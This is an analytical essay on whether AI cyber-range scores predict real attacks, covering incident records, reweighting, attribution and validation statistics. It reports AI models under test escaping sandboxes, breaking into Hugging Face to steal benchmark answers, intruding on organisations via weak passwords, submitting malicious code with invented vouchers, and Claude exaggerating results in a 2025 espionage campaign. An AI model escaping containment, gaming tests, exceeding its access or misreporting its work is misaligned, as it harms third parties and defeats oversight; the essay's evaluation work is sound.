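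The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, received reports from Mythos Preview that contained only one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would have found. It may equally mean that curl had few flaws left for anyone to find. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same unexamined code, and have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

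These records would be hard to interpret as a measure of harm even if spending had stayed constant, because a flaw usually enters them when somebody reports it, often with a fix. More recorded flaws could mean that defenders are getting ahead of attackers, or that attackers have more to exploit at companies that update slowly. The records are evidence of what models can find, but not of how often attacks succeed.

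### When models under test reached real systems

The strongest evidence that the skills transfer to real systems came from containment failures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, on a benchmark of exploitation tasks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape the isolated test environment and reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke into its production systems and took solutions from its database. Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

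OpenAI concluded that the abilities measured on AISI's ranges apply in real settings. The incident supports that much, since the target was a real technology company whose working defences nobody had prepared for the test. It also weakens any argument that a model is harmless if it fails a hard range, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in despite never solving Zero Energy. However, the stronger model may have done the difficult work.

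Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no others as severe.

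At AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outside parties.

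These cases prove that models can break into real organisations without a person directing each step, so success in a simulation can carry over to real systems. But they provide no usable success rate, so they don't rule out that a model would take over fewer than one in twenty typical companies.

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about 0.002%, but this is not a success rate, because almost none of those runs involved an attempt on a real system. Calculating one would require the number of real organisations that the models seriously attacked, which nobody set out to record. The developers were also looking for serious cases, so they may have left out attempts that failed early. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 has a clear denominator, but it measures how often agents misbehaved, not how often they gained access. Some prompts in that test wrongly led the agent to think that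 the task had no permitted solution. The runs were also not independent, because later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

Anthropic tried to measure how often its models would take harmful actions by recreating elements of the incidents in simulations. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one simulation, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Simulated incidents have the same external validity problem as cyber ranges, and it affects measurements of the model's choices as well as its skill.

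In one of the accidents, an unreleased Claude model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and eventually got into one. These figures don't give a success rate, because a quick scan is not a full attack and the model had no reason to break into every target it could. But the case shows that a low success rate does little to protect companies as a group. If only one system in 2,000 had a weakness that the model could use, the chance of finding at least one such system among 9,000 would be 99% (1 − (1999/2000)⁹⁰⁰⁰). For a criminal who will take any victim, the number of targets within reach can matter more than the success rate against each one.

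### Reweighting a score for a different mix of networks

If evaluators have tested a model on several types of network, they can estimate its success across a population of companies by weighting the results:

success rate in the target setting = sum over all types of (success rate on that type × share of that type in the target setting)

Suppose a model takes over weakly defended networks in 90% of runs, networks with automatic monitoring in 40%, and networks with security staff on duty in 10%. The table applies these invented rates to two groups of companies.

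| Type of network | Success rate | Share in group A | Contribution | Share in group B | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.9 | 70% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Monitored | 0.4 | 25% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Staffed | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | 50% | 0.05 |
| All | | 100% | 0.74 | 100% | 0.30 |

The same model gets the same results on each type of network in both groups, but it would take over about three-quarters of the networks in group A and less than a third of those in group B, because the groups contain different mixes of types. People who disagree about whether a range score "applies to real companies" may have different companies in mind.

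Reweighting is valid only under certain conditions. Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, showed how to tell when a causal result from an experiment in one population also holds in another where nobody can run the experiment. The evaluator draws a "selection diagram", with arrows from causes to effects and a mark on every factor that may differ between the two populations. The evaluator then uses rules of causal algebra to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the result in the new population and, if so, which findings to combine and how.

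The sum above is valid only if the diagram shows that, once we know a network's type, no other difference between the range and the real world affects whether the attack succeeds. If real staff respond to alerts and the simulated network has no staff, that difference affects success directly, and no choice of weights will correct for it. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) describes the task as deciding whether what two populations have in common outweighs their differences, and gives examples in which transfer is impossible. The method cannot check the diagram itself, so if the evaluator forgets to mark a difference, an invalid transfer will appear valid.

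In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) use four headings similar to Cronbach's: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The weights correct only for differences in population, here the mix of companies. An evaluator has to argue separately that the other three are similar enough, or run new tests.

### How the weighted estimate can go wrong

Systems of the same type may still differ in ways that affect the model's success rate. Perhaps real monitored networks produce so many false alarms that people ignore the alarms, and the model would succeed on 60% of these networks instead of 40%. The estimate would then rise from 0.74 to 0.79 for group A and from 0.30 to 0.38 for group B. The evaluator can try several plausible rates in this way to see which type most needs better data.

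Some types of company may never have been tested. If a fifth of the companies run entirely on cloud services and the rest resemble group A, the known part contributes 0.8 × 0.735, or 0.59. The untested fifth could add between 0 and 0.20, so the estimate is a range from 0.59 to 0.79. Leaving out the cloud companies and reporting 0.74 would amount to assuming that they are as easy to attack as the others.

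Shares of companies are the right weights if a government wants to know how many networks a model could take over. To estimate how many attacks will succeed, it needs shares of attacks instead, because attackers prefer weak targets. If 60% of attacks on group B hit its weak networks, 30% the monitored ones and 10% the staffed ones, the expected success rate per attack would be 0.67, more than twice the 0.30 for a company picked at random, even though the defences are the same.

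Finally, the rates are uncertain. With ten runs on one network of each type, chance variation between runs alone gives each group's estimate a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Differences between networks of the same type would widen that margin, but one network per type is too few to estimate by how much.

Field tests can check the result. If the estimate of 0.30 for group B is right, a model that attacks 20 companies chosen at random from the group should take over about six. If it took over one or none, the estimate would almost certainly be too high, because a true rate of 0.30 would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Companies that volunteer are not a random sample, but the evaluator can record each volunteer's type and calculate the expected number of takeovers for that mix. The test then checks the rates for each type without depending on national shares.

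Evaluators can look for some of these faults before approaching any company. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested agents that defend networks by replaying the same simulated ransomware attack in three formats that companies use for security logs. Two simple rule-based agents detected all five stages of the attack in every format. But in one format, which stores a program and its network connection in separate rows, one of the agents could name the program responsible for only three of the stages. When the researchers added a step that joined the rows, it could name the program for all five stages. In a single run with Claude Opus 4.8, the model detected all five stages in the first two formats but only one in the third.

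The experiment is very small and studies defenders rather than attackers, but evaluators of attacking models can borrow its design. They would build several networks meant to represent one type, with the same underlying weaknesses but different software and layouts, and record the stage at which each run stops. If a model takes over one "monitored" network in nine runs out of ten and another in only two out of ten, "monitored" is too broad a category to report a single success rate for. The stage at which the failed runs stop suggests which feature to use to split the category, and the evaluator then needs to find out how many companies have that feature.

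## Building an outcome measure from incident records

Field tests can show that a model is able to break into real networks. A government deciding whether to restrict the model also wants to know how much harm attackers do with it that they could not have done without it. Nobody records this extra harm, so an evaluator has to build a substitute measure from records that companies, police forces, insurers and journalists keep for other purposes.

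Psychologists who check hiring tests against later job performance need a good outcome measure, and they call the difficulty of finding one the criterion problem. A measure is deficient if it misses part of what matters and contaminated if it includes things that don't. Crash records have both flaws as a measure for checking a driving test, because they omit the minor collisions that many drivers never report and include crashes that another driver caused.

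News coverage in May 2026 contaminated the record of cyber incidents by labelling breaches that began with a software flaw as AI-related. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began when attackers exploited a software flaw. In its press release, Verizon (2026) wrote that these breaches began with exploitation "in an AI world". Reuters' headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), called them AI-related, and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) made the same mistake. The 31% covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, with or without AI. An evaluator who relied on the headlines would count roughly 6,000 breaches as AI attacks without checking whether AI played a part in any of them.

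### The 2025 espionage campaign

One of the most detailed public records of an AI-run attack is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the report, Anthropic's staff spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. They confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

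Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated them by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

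Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but this percentage has no clear unit. In one example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Another company might count commands or decisions instead, so evaluators should not compare such percentages across reports.

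This case does not give a reliable success rate. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about 17% of its targets, but Anthropic's bans interrupted the campaign, and there may have been intrusions that Anthropic could not confirm. It could see only what the group did with Claude. It also did not describe the victims' defences, estimate their losses or say which version of Claude the group used. Without the version, nobody can match the case to a score on a cyber range.

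### What developers and security companies can see

Developers have the best evidence of AI use because they hold the attackers' prompts. They know much less about what happened to the victims, and nothing about attackers who use only another company's model. No developer can see the prompts of attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

Developers also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents the most notable and novel cases, which the company says are not typical. None of the cyber cases involved its Mythos-class models. That may be because the safeguards worked, because few people had access or because Anthropic missed some misuse. So we cannot tell from these cases whether Claude Mythos Preview's high scores on cyber ranges were followed by harm.

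*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to develop malicious software or other attack tools, but only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it over-represents well-documented misuse.

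Accounts also can't be counted as attacks, because some of the 832 may never have had a victim. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk by adding ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Someone who built working malware but never used it could therefore get a high score. Scoring accounts this way helps investigators decide whom to look at first, but it would distort a measure of harm.

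Google can sometimes see both an attacker's use of AI and the attack on the victim. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini model, the company's research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. The November edition also covers AI tools made by other companies. Microsoft can see attacks on customers of its email, login and Windows products. Both companies sell security services, which gives them a reason to emphasise threats, and both know most about their own customers.

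### Records that start with the victim

Other records begin with a breach, a faulty program or a financial loss. They are usually better evidence of harm than a developer's logs, but much worse evidence of AI use.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Cases it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' misuse reports | Accounts or campaigns using their models | Other models, most effects on victims | Novel and well-documented misuse |
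| Google's and Microsoft's threat reports | Campaigns that their staff or products detect | Attacks that neither company can see | New techniques, attacks on customers |
| Breach notifications to regulators | Breaches of personal data | Theft of designs or other secrets | Organisations that know and follow the rules |
| CISA's list of exploited flaws | Flaws that attackers have used | The number of victims, attacks with stolen passwords | Flaws that somebody has investigated |
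| Verizon's annual data | Incidents that its contributors share | Failed and unnoticed attacks | Ransomware, publicly disclosed breaches |
| Insurers' claims | Losses that policyholders claim for | Uninsured victims, losses too small to claim | Companies that buy insurance |
| Public AI incident databases | Events that somebody has linked to AI | Attacks that stay out of the news | Newsworthy cases |

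In Britain, an organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Few victims can work out in three days whether the attacker used AI. An evaluator who relies on these notifications should therefore look for later findings about the same breach.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists software flaws once it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited them. A flaw gets one entry whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand, so the length of the list is a poor measure of harm. The list is more useful for describing victims' defences. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, and that the median fix took 43 days.

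Verizon's data are the broadest of these sources, with contributors that include police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach is an incident in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data. The previous edition had 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Verizon counts what its contributors share and does not sample all breaches at random, so the increase of about 80% is not evidence that breaches rose by that much.

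Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, explains in an appendix to Verizon's report why its percentages are not probabilities. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, the record is detailed enough and a contributor has access to it. These conditions can distort the mix of attacks in the data. Suppose ransomware gangs and spies each break into 100 companies. If 90 of the ransomware victims notice but only 30 of the spies' victims do, ransomware will account for 75% of the noticed attacks, even though it made up half of all the break-ins.

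Unlike most other sources, insurers know the amount of each claim and the number of companies they insure, so they can calculate losses per insured company. But insured companies may have better defences than others, since insurers often ask about security before selling a policy.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for finding cases, but coders should trace each case to whoever investigated it. Otherwise, mistaken headlines, such as those about Verizon's 31% figure, could enter the data as findings.

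### Why AI involvement is hard to attribute

Incident responders can usually see the commands an intruder ran, but not whether a person or a model wrote them, so they have to look for clues. In a May report, Google said it had "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to help develop a previously unknown exploit. It cited the code's textbook-like explanatory comments, tidy formatting and invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini and did not identify another.

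Such clues are more likely to identify careless attackers, because careful ones can delete the comments. They will also become less informative as more honest programmers write code with AI and more attackers learn from it. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program in the same report, left much better evidence because it contained a prompt and sent it to a named version of Gemini. But finding the program does not show that it harmed anyone.

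Proof that an attacker used AI does not show that AI made a difference. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that incident and threat reports rarely allow analysts to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because it may have other causes. A rise in recorded attacks, for example, may reflect better detection. They judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, but that its contribution to the theft of data and passwords appears limited. They add that some of the thieves would probably not have attacked without AI.

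Verizon provides some evidence on what attackers could have done without AI. For the malicious software that attackers developed with AI, a median of 55 existing programs did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with at most one known example. The attackers could often have used an existing tool, although AI may have saved them time or let less skilled people do the work. Evaluators could estimate the difference AI made by comparing what groups achieved before and after they adopted it, alongside similar groups that didn't.

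Judgements about AI's role also go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November, Google had found an AI agent writing and launching exploits for already patched flaws without human input. This goes further than the 2025 campaign, in which people approved each move to exploitation, though it may not have been a whole attack. Coders should therefore date every entry and be able to revise it.

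### Coding each incident

To combine these sources, evaluators need rules for turning each account into the same set of entries. The first rule defines an event. A workable definition is one group's unauthorised access to one organisation's systems, confirmed by the victim or by an investigator who has seen the evidence. Break-ins by models under test and failed attempts belong in separate files. Each event should have a campaign number so evaluators can count either campaigns or victims.

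The definition can greatly change the total. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Under this definition, the break-in is one event with about 200 secondary victims. Counting each customer separately would give it as much weight as about 200 separate break-ins.

The next step is to grade the evidence of AI use.

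| Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | A developer's logs, or malicious software that contacts a model |
| Inferred | Features of the code or behaviour, with the investigator's reasons |
| Suspected | Only unusual speed or volume, or the attacker's own boast |
| Ruled out | A nearly complete record of how the attacker worked, with no sign of AI |
| Unknown | Anything else |

AI use will be unknown in most incidents, and the way evaluators treat these cases can determine the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incidents have direct or inferred evidence of AI use, investigators have ruled it out in 150, and the other 800 are unknown. Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves such cases out of its sample sizes. Doing the same here gives a rate of 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. Counting the unknown cases as attacks without AI gives 5%. The true share could be anywhere from 5% to 85%, since all 800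 unknown cases could have involved AI. The 25% figure is a fair estimate only if the 200 known cases resemble the rest, which is unlikely if investigators look hardest where they already suspect AI.

For each stage of the attack, coders then record whether the model did nothing, gave advice, acted with a person's approval or acted alone. They can use the same seven stages as for checking a range's coverage, so that they can compare the range with real attacks. A list of techniques is not enough. Guru and colleagues found that the 2025 spying group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that they rated medium-risk. The group stood out because its AI agent linked the techniques together and decided what to do next, which ATT&CK has no code for.

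The remaining entries are the model and its version, the victim's defences and the loss. A record of the 2025 campaign under this scheme describes the attacker fairly fully but includes almost nothing about the victims.

| Entry | The 2025 espionage campaign |
| --- | --- |
| Event | One campaign, about 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Evidence of AI use | Direct |
| Reconnaissance | Model nearly alone, after people chose the targets |
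| Exploitation | Model acted with approval |
| Actions on objectives | Model collected and sorted data, people approved what to take |
| Model | Claude, through Claude Code, version unknown |
| Victims' defences | Unknown |
| Loss | Unknown |

Coders should mark unknown losses as unknown, not as zero. They should record money, days of lost business and stolen records separately, and note who made each estimate. Ransom payments alone would be an incomplete measure, because 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay, and some of them may have been unable to work for weeks. Losses are also very uneven. The median ransom was $139,875, while the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and cost £1.9 billion. Evaluators should report the number of attacks separately from the total loss, because omitting one case of that size could change the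 total more than omitting thousands of ordinary ones.

Two people should code every incident independently, without knowing how the models scored on cyber ranges. A coder who knows that a model scored well may be more likely to attribute an ambiguous incident to it. Scores and incidents would then appear to agree partly because of the coder's expectations.

Simple agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved AI. They agree on 15 that did and 75 that didn't, and each says yes to five that the other rejects. They agree 90% of the time, but since each says yes to 20% of cases, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

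kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

This is below the minimum of 0.80 that Caban suggests for scores used to decide deployment. The coders should discuss their disagreements, clarify the rules and test them on new cases.

Anyone who changes a category in the outcome measure should also recode the old cases. The share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell to 13% in Verizon's latest data, but Security Point Break (2026) reports that part of the fall came from a change in Verizon's categories. Someone who compared these data with the earlier edition's without knowing this would overstate how much attackers' behaviour had changed.

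### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Careful coding cannot add incidents that no source contains, but the overlap between two sources can give a rough idea of how many are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one list has 60 AI-assisted intrusions, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the 40 cases on the second, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200:

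estimated total = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different intrusions (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 would be missing from both. The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. A version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 191 intrusions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 117 to 265.

The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous attacks usually break this assumption. Suppose there are 500 intrusions, 100 conspicuous and 400 quiet. The first list catches 50 conspicuous and 10 quiet ones, and the second catches 24 conspicuous and 16 quiet ones. If the lists are independent within each group, they should share about 12 conspicuous cases and almost no quiet ones. These are the same totals as before, so the formula again gives about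 200, which is 300 too few.

Lists can also depend on each other because their compilers share data. The median attacker in Verizon's report used AI for 15 known techniques, and the median in Guru and colleagues' study was 16, but these figures are not independent because Anthropic gave Verizon some of its results. If most attackers use only one company's model, however, two developers' lists will share few cases and the formula will give too high a total. A list of insurance claims and a list of one developer's cases would share less data, but evaluators would need to limit both to the same kind of attack, period and countries.

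Matching cases is difficult too, because reports often leave out victims' names and companies label attackers differently. Anthropic calls one suspected Russian espionage group GTG-20006, while public reporting links it to the name Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft used a third name, CaptiveCrunch, for the group's method of attacking hotel WiFi guests. If coders missed four of the 12 shared cases in the example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. Coders should therefore record dates, sectors, countries and methods as well as names, and calculate the total with and without the doubtful matches.

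Separate estimates for conspicuous and quiet attacks would reduce the error from mixing them, but the lists may share too few quiet cases for a usable estimate of those. A third list would help evaluators check whether the first two are independent. Some attacks cannot appear on any list, such as one in which a spy runs an open-weight model privately and the victim never notices. The overlap between lists cannot be used to estimate how many such attacks there are.

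## Testing whether scores predict incidents

An evaluator with a record of incidents can check whether high scores on cyber ranges predict real attacks. There are few AI models to compare, so the best precedent is research on software flaws, where there are tens of thousands of cases. Security staff score these flaws to decide which to fix first, and researchers have checked the scores against which flaws attackers exploited.

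### Severity scores and exploited flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A person judges features such as whether an attacker can use the flaw over a network and how much damage it allows, and a formula turns these judgements into a score. In guidance, the US government told organisations to use CVSS when deciding what to fix, though it was never meant to measure the risk of attack. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested how well it guided those decisions.

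They took 49,599 flaws from the US national database and looked for them in the security company Symantec's records of real attacks.

| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Exploited, by Symantec's records | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (9 or more) | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Medium (6 to 9) | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Low (below 6) | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

Attackers were about seven times as likely to exploit a high-scoring flaw as a low-scoring one, so the score had some predictive value. But a company that fixed only the high-scoring flaws would have missed more than half of the flaws attackers exploited, and over 90% of its repairs would have gone to flaws that Symantec never saw exploited.

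This comparison may be unfair to CVSS, because the database includes old and rare software whose flaws Symantec might not detect. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) therefore adds a case-control study, the design that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Medical researchers start with people who have the disease, find similar people who don't, and compare how many in each group smoked. Allodi and Massacci start with exploited flaws, find similar flaws that weren't exploited, and compare how many in each group had high scores.

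The study used 400 random samples of flaws with impact ratings similar to those of the exploited ones. In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws with medium or high CVSS scores and 1.4% of those with low scores, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.3). Of the exploited flaws, 92% had a medium or high score (the test's sensitivity). Of the flaws with no recorded exploitation, only 24% had a low score (its specificity). CVSS scores were therefore a poor guide to which flaws people could safely leave for later.

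The design may have understated CVSS's predictive value, though. Impact ratings are part of the score, so matching on them probably removed some of that value. Symantec's records also show only whether attackers used a flaw, not how often, and they miss many attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Allodi and Massacci do not extend their conclusion to such attacks.

Evidence of criminals' interest predicted exploitation much better than severity did. About 76% of the flaws for which criminals sold ready-made exploits on the black market appeared in Symantec's records, compared with about 4% of flaws that had only a published demonstration of an exploit. Like CVSS, a range score measures what an attacker could do, so it is likely to be a weak guide to what attackers choose to do.

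Inconsistent scoring also weakens prediction. In a survey reported in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of the people who assign CVSS scores found the system inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful. If a flaw's score depends partly on who rates it, that part of the score cannot help predict attacks.

### A score built to predict exploitation

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes a score built from exploitation records instead of severity. The first version estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a flaw within 12 months of its disclosure. It used only 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that version 3 forecast exploitation over the next 30 days and used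 6.4 million observed attempts.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) gives the two measures that researchers use to compare such scores:

efficiency = exploited flaws among those selected for repair ÷ all flaws selected

coverage = exploited flaws among those selected for repair ÷ all exploited flaws

In Allodi and Massacci's data, repairing every flaw with a medium or high score gives 79% coverage and 3.6% efficiency. Repairing only the high-scoring flaws gives 48% coverage and 8.7% efficiency. A score that predicts well raises one measure without lowering the other much.

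The F1 score is 2 × efficiency × coverage ÷ (efficiency + coverage). *SecScore* (2024) lists F1 scores of 0.299, 0.451 and 0.728 for the first three versions of EPSS. Those figures come from three separate papers, so differences in the data may explain some of the improvement.

The current version, EPSS v5, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a fairer comparison, in which versions 4 and 5 ranked flaws on the same data from May. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The company generates the scores and sells services based on them, so it has an interest in good results. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), outsiders cannot get the underlying data or code, but they can download the scores for any past day. Anyone with independent records of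 attacks can therefore check the forecasts.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that EPSS's inputs include recent attacks seen by sensors and decoy systems. This makes EPSS's accuracy easy to overrate, because some of it may come from attackers continuing to exploit the same flaws. Predicting those cases helps a company choose what to repair, but a simple list of last month's exploited flaws might predict them nearly as well.

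AI evaluators can copy the EPSS method more easily than its sample size. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) counts about 12,000 flaws that attackers exploit each month. An AI evaluator is unlikely to have results for even a dozen models on the same range.

### Ranking models by score and misuse

The closest equivalent of the CVSS study would rank AI models by range score and by recorded misuse, then measure how well the rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

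ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

With six models, the rank correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. Of the 720 possible orderings of six models, 24 (3.3%) give a correlation at least that strong in either direction. The next value down, 0.829, is not significant because 5.8% of orderings give a correlation at least that strong. To reach 0.886, the two rankings can differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbouring models. With 20 models, a correlation of about 0.45 is enough.

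A test with only six models will usually miss a moderate relationship between scores and misuse, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that scores don't predict misuse. Adding several versions of the same model increases the sample size but provides less information than adding unrelated models, because the versions share most of their training and often the same users.

Testing only strong models makes the relationship look weaker still. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it affects hiring tests because employers see the job performance only of people they hired. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, then:

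restricted correlation = *u* × *r* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

In this formula, *r* is the correlation among all models and *u* is the spread of scores in the restricted group divided by the spread in the full group. If *r* is 0.53 and the evaluator tests only strong models, whose scores have half the spread of the full group, the correlation falls to 0.30. Evaluators can invert the formula to correct for the restriction, but the correction also magnifies the uncertainty. Including older and weaker models in the test is better, partly because criminals often use cheap models that are no longer at the frontier.

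Unreliable scores also lower the correlation. In the earlier illustration, one range with ten runs per model had a generalisability coefficient of 0.49. That would reduce a correlation of 0.53 to 0.37 (0.53 × √0.49), even if the misuse records contained no errors.

Evaluators should also divide misuse counts by the number of users. Suppose a weak model has 100 million users and 200 recorded cases of misuse, while a strong one has 10,000 approved users and a single case. The weak model has 2 cases per million users and the strong one has 100. The comparison still isn't fair, because the developer vetted the strong model's users and probably watched them more closely. Evaluators should at least record the number of users, the months since release, the price and the safeguards, and compare models that are similar in these respects. With so few models, they will rarely find good matches.

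### Before and after a release

A before-and-after analysis covers one model over many months instead of many models at one time. The evaluator plots monthly attacks, estimates the trend before the model's release and checks whether later months depart from it. A comparison series helps separate the effect of the release from general changes in reporting. For example, if breaches by hacking rise from 200 to 320 a month and breaches from misdirected emails rise from 100 to 120, better reporting might explain a 20% rise in both. Hacking breaches would then have reached 240 anyway, and the other 80 a month would have other causes.

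Before seeing the data, the evaluator has to choose how long after a model's release to check for a rise in attacks. Developers release models so often that some release will precede almost any rise in attacks. An evaluator who tries 12 delays, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹²).

A model's release may also be the wrong event to study. ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, appeared in July 2026. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Such tools may run on models that have been available for months, so an analysis of model releases alone could miss the effect of a new tool.

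### Matching stages of an attack

Evaluators can get more evidence from a few models by listing the attack stages each model completes in tests and the stages it has performed without help in real cases, then checking how far the lists agree. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 tended to stall after step 11 of the cyber range The Last Ones. If the range represents real networks well, people who attack companies with that model should have to take over at a similar point.

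Suppose a model passes five of seven stages in tests and performs five of seven in real cases. The two sets would match exactly by chance one time in 21. But early stages tend to be easier for every model, so anyone could guess that AI would handle those. The scores are informative only if they predict better than that guess. The two sets can also differ for reasons unrelated to ability, because an attacker who already has a good program for one stage doesn't need a model for it.

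The Hacker News reports that in October a China-based group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them, or at most 4.5%. This rate can't be compared with the models' much higher success rate on Zero Energy, because nobody has said which model the group used, how hard it tried each target or whether it wanted control of a whole network.

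In the other campaign, a group's AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Zero Energy has no cloud services, so its scores could not have predicted whether this kind of attack would succeed.

### Forecasts made in advance

An evaluator who explains an attack after it happens can nearly always find a test result that fits. Registering forecasts beforehand prevents this. An NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 forecast that AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The forecast gives a direction and a date, but it doesn't specify how large the increase would be or which records would show it.

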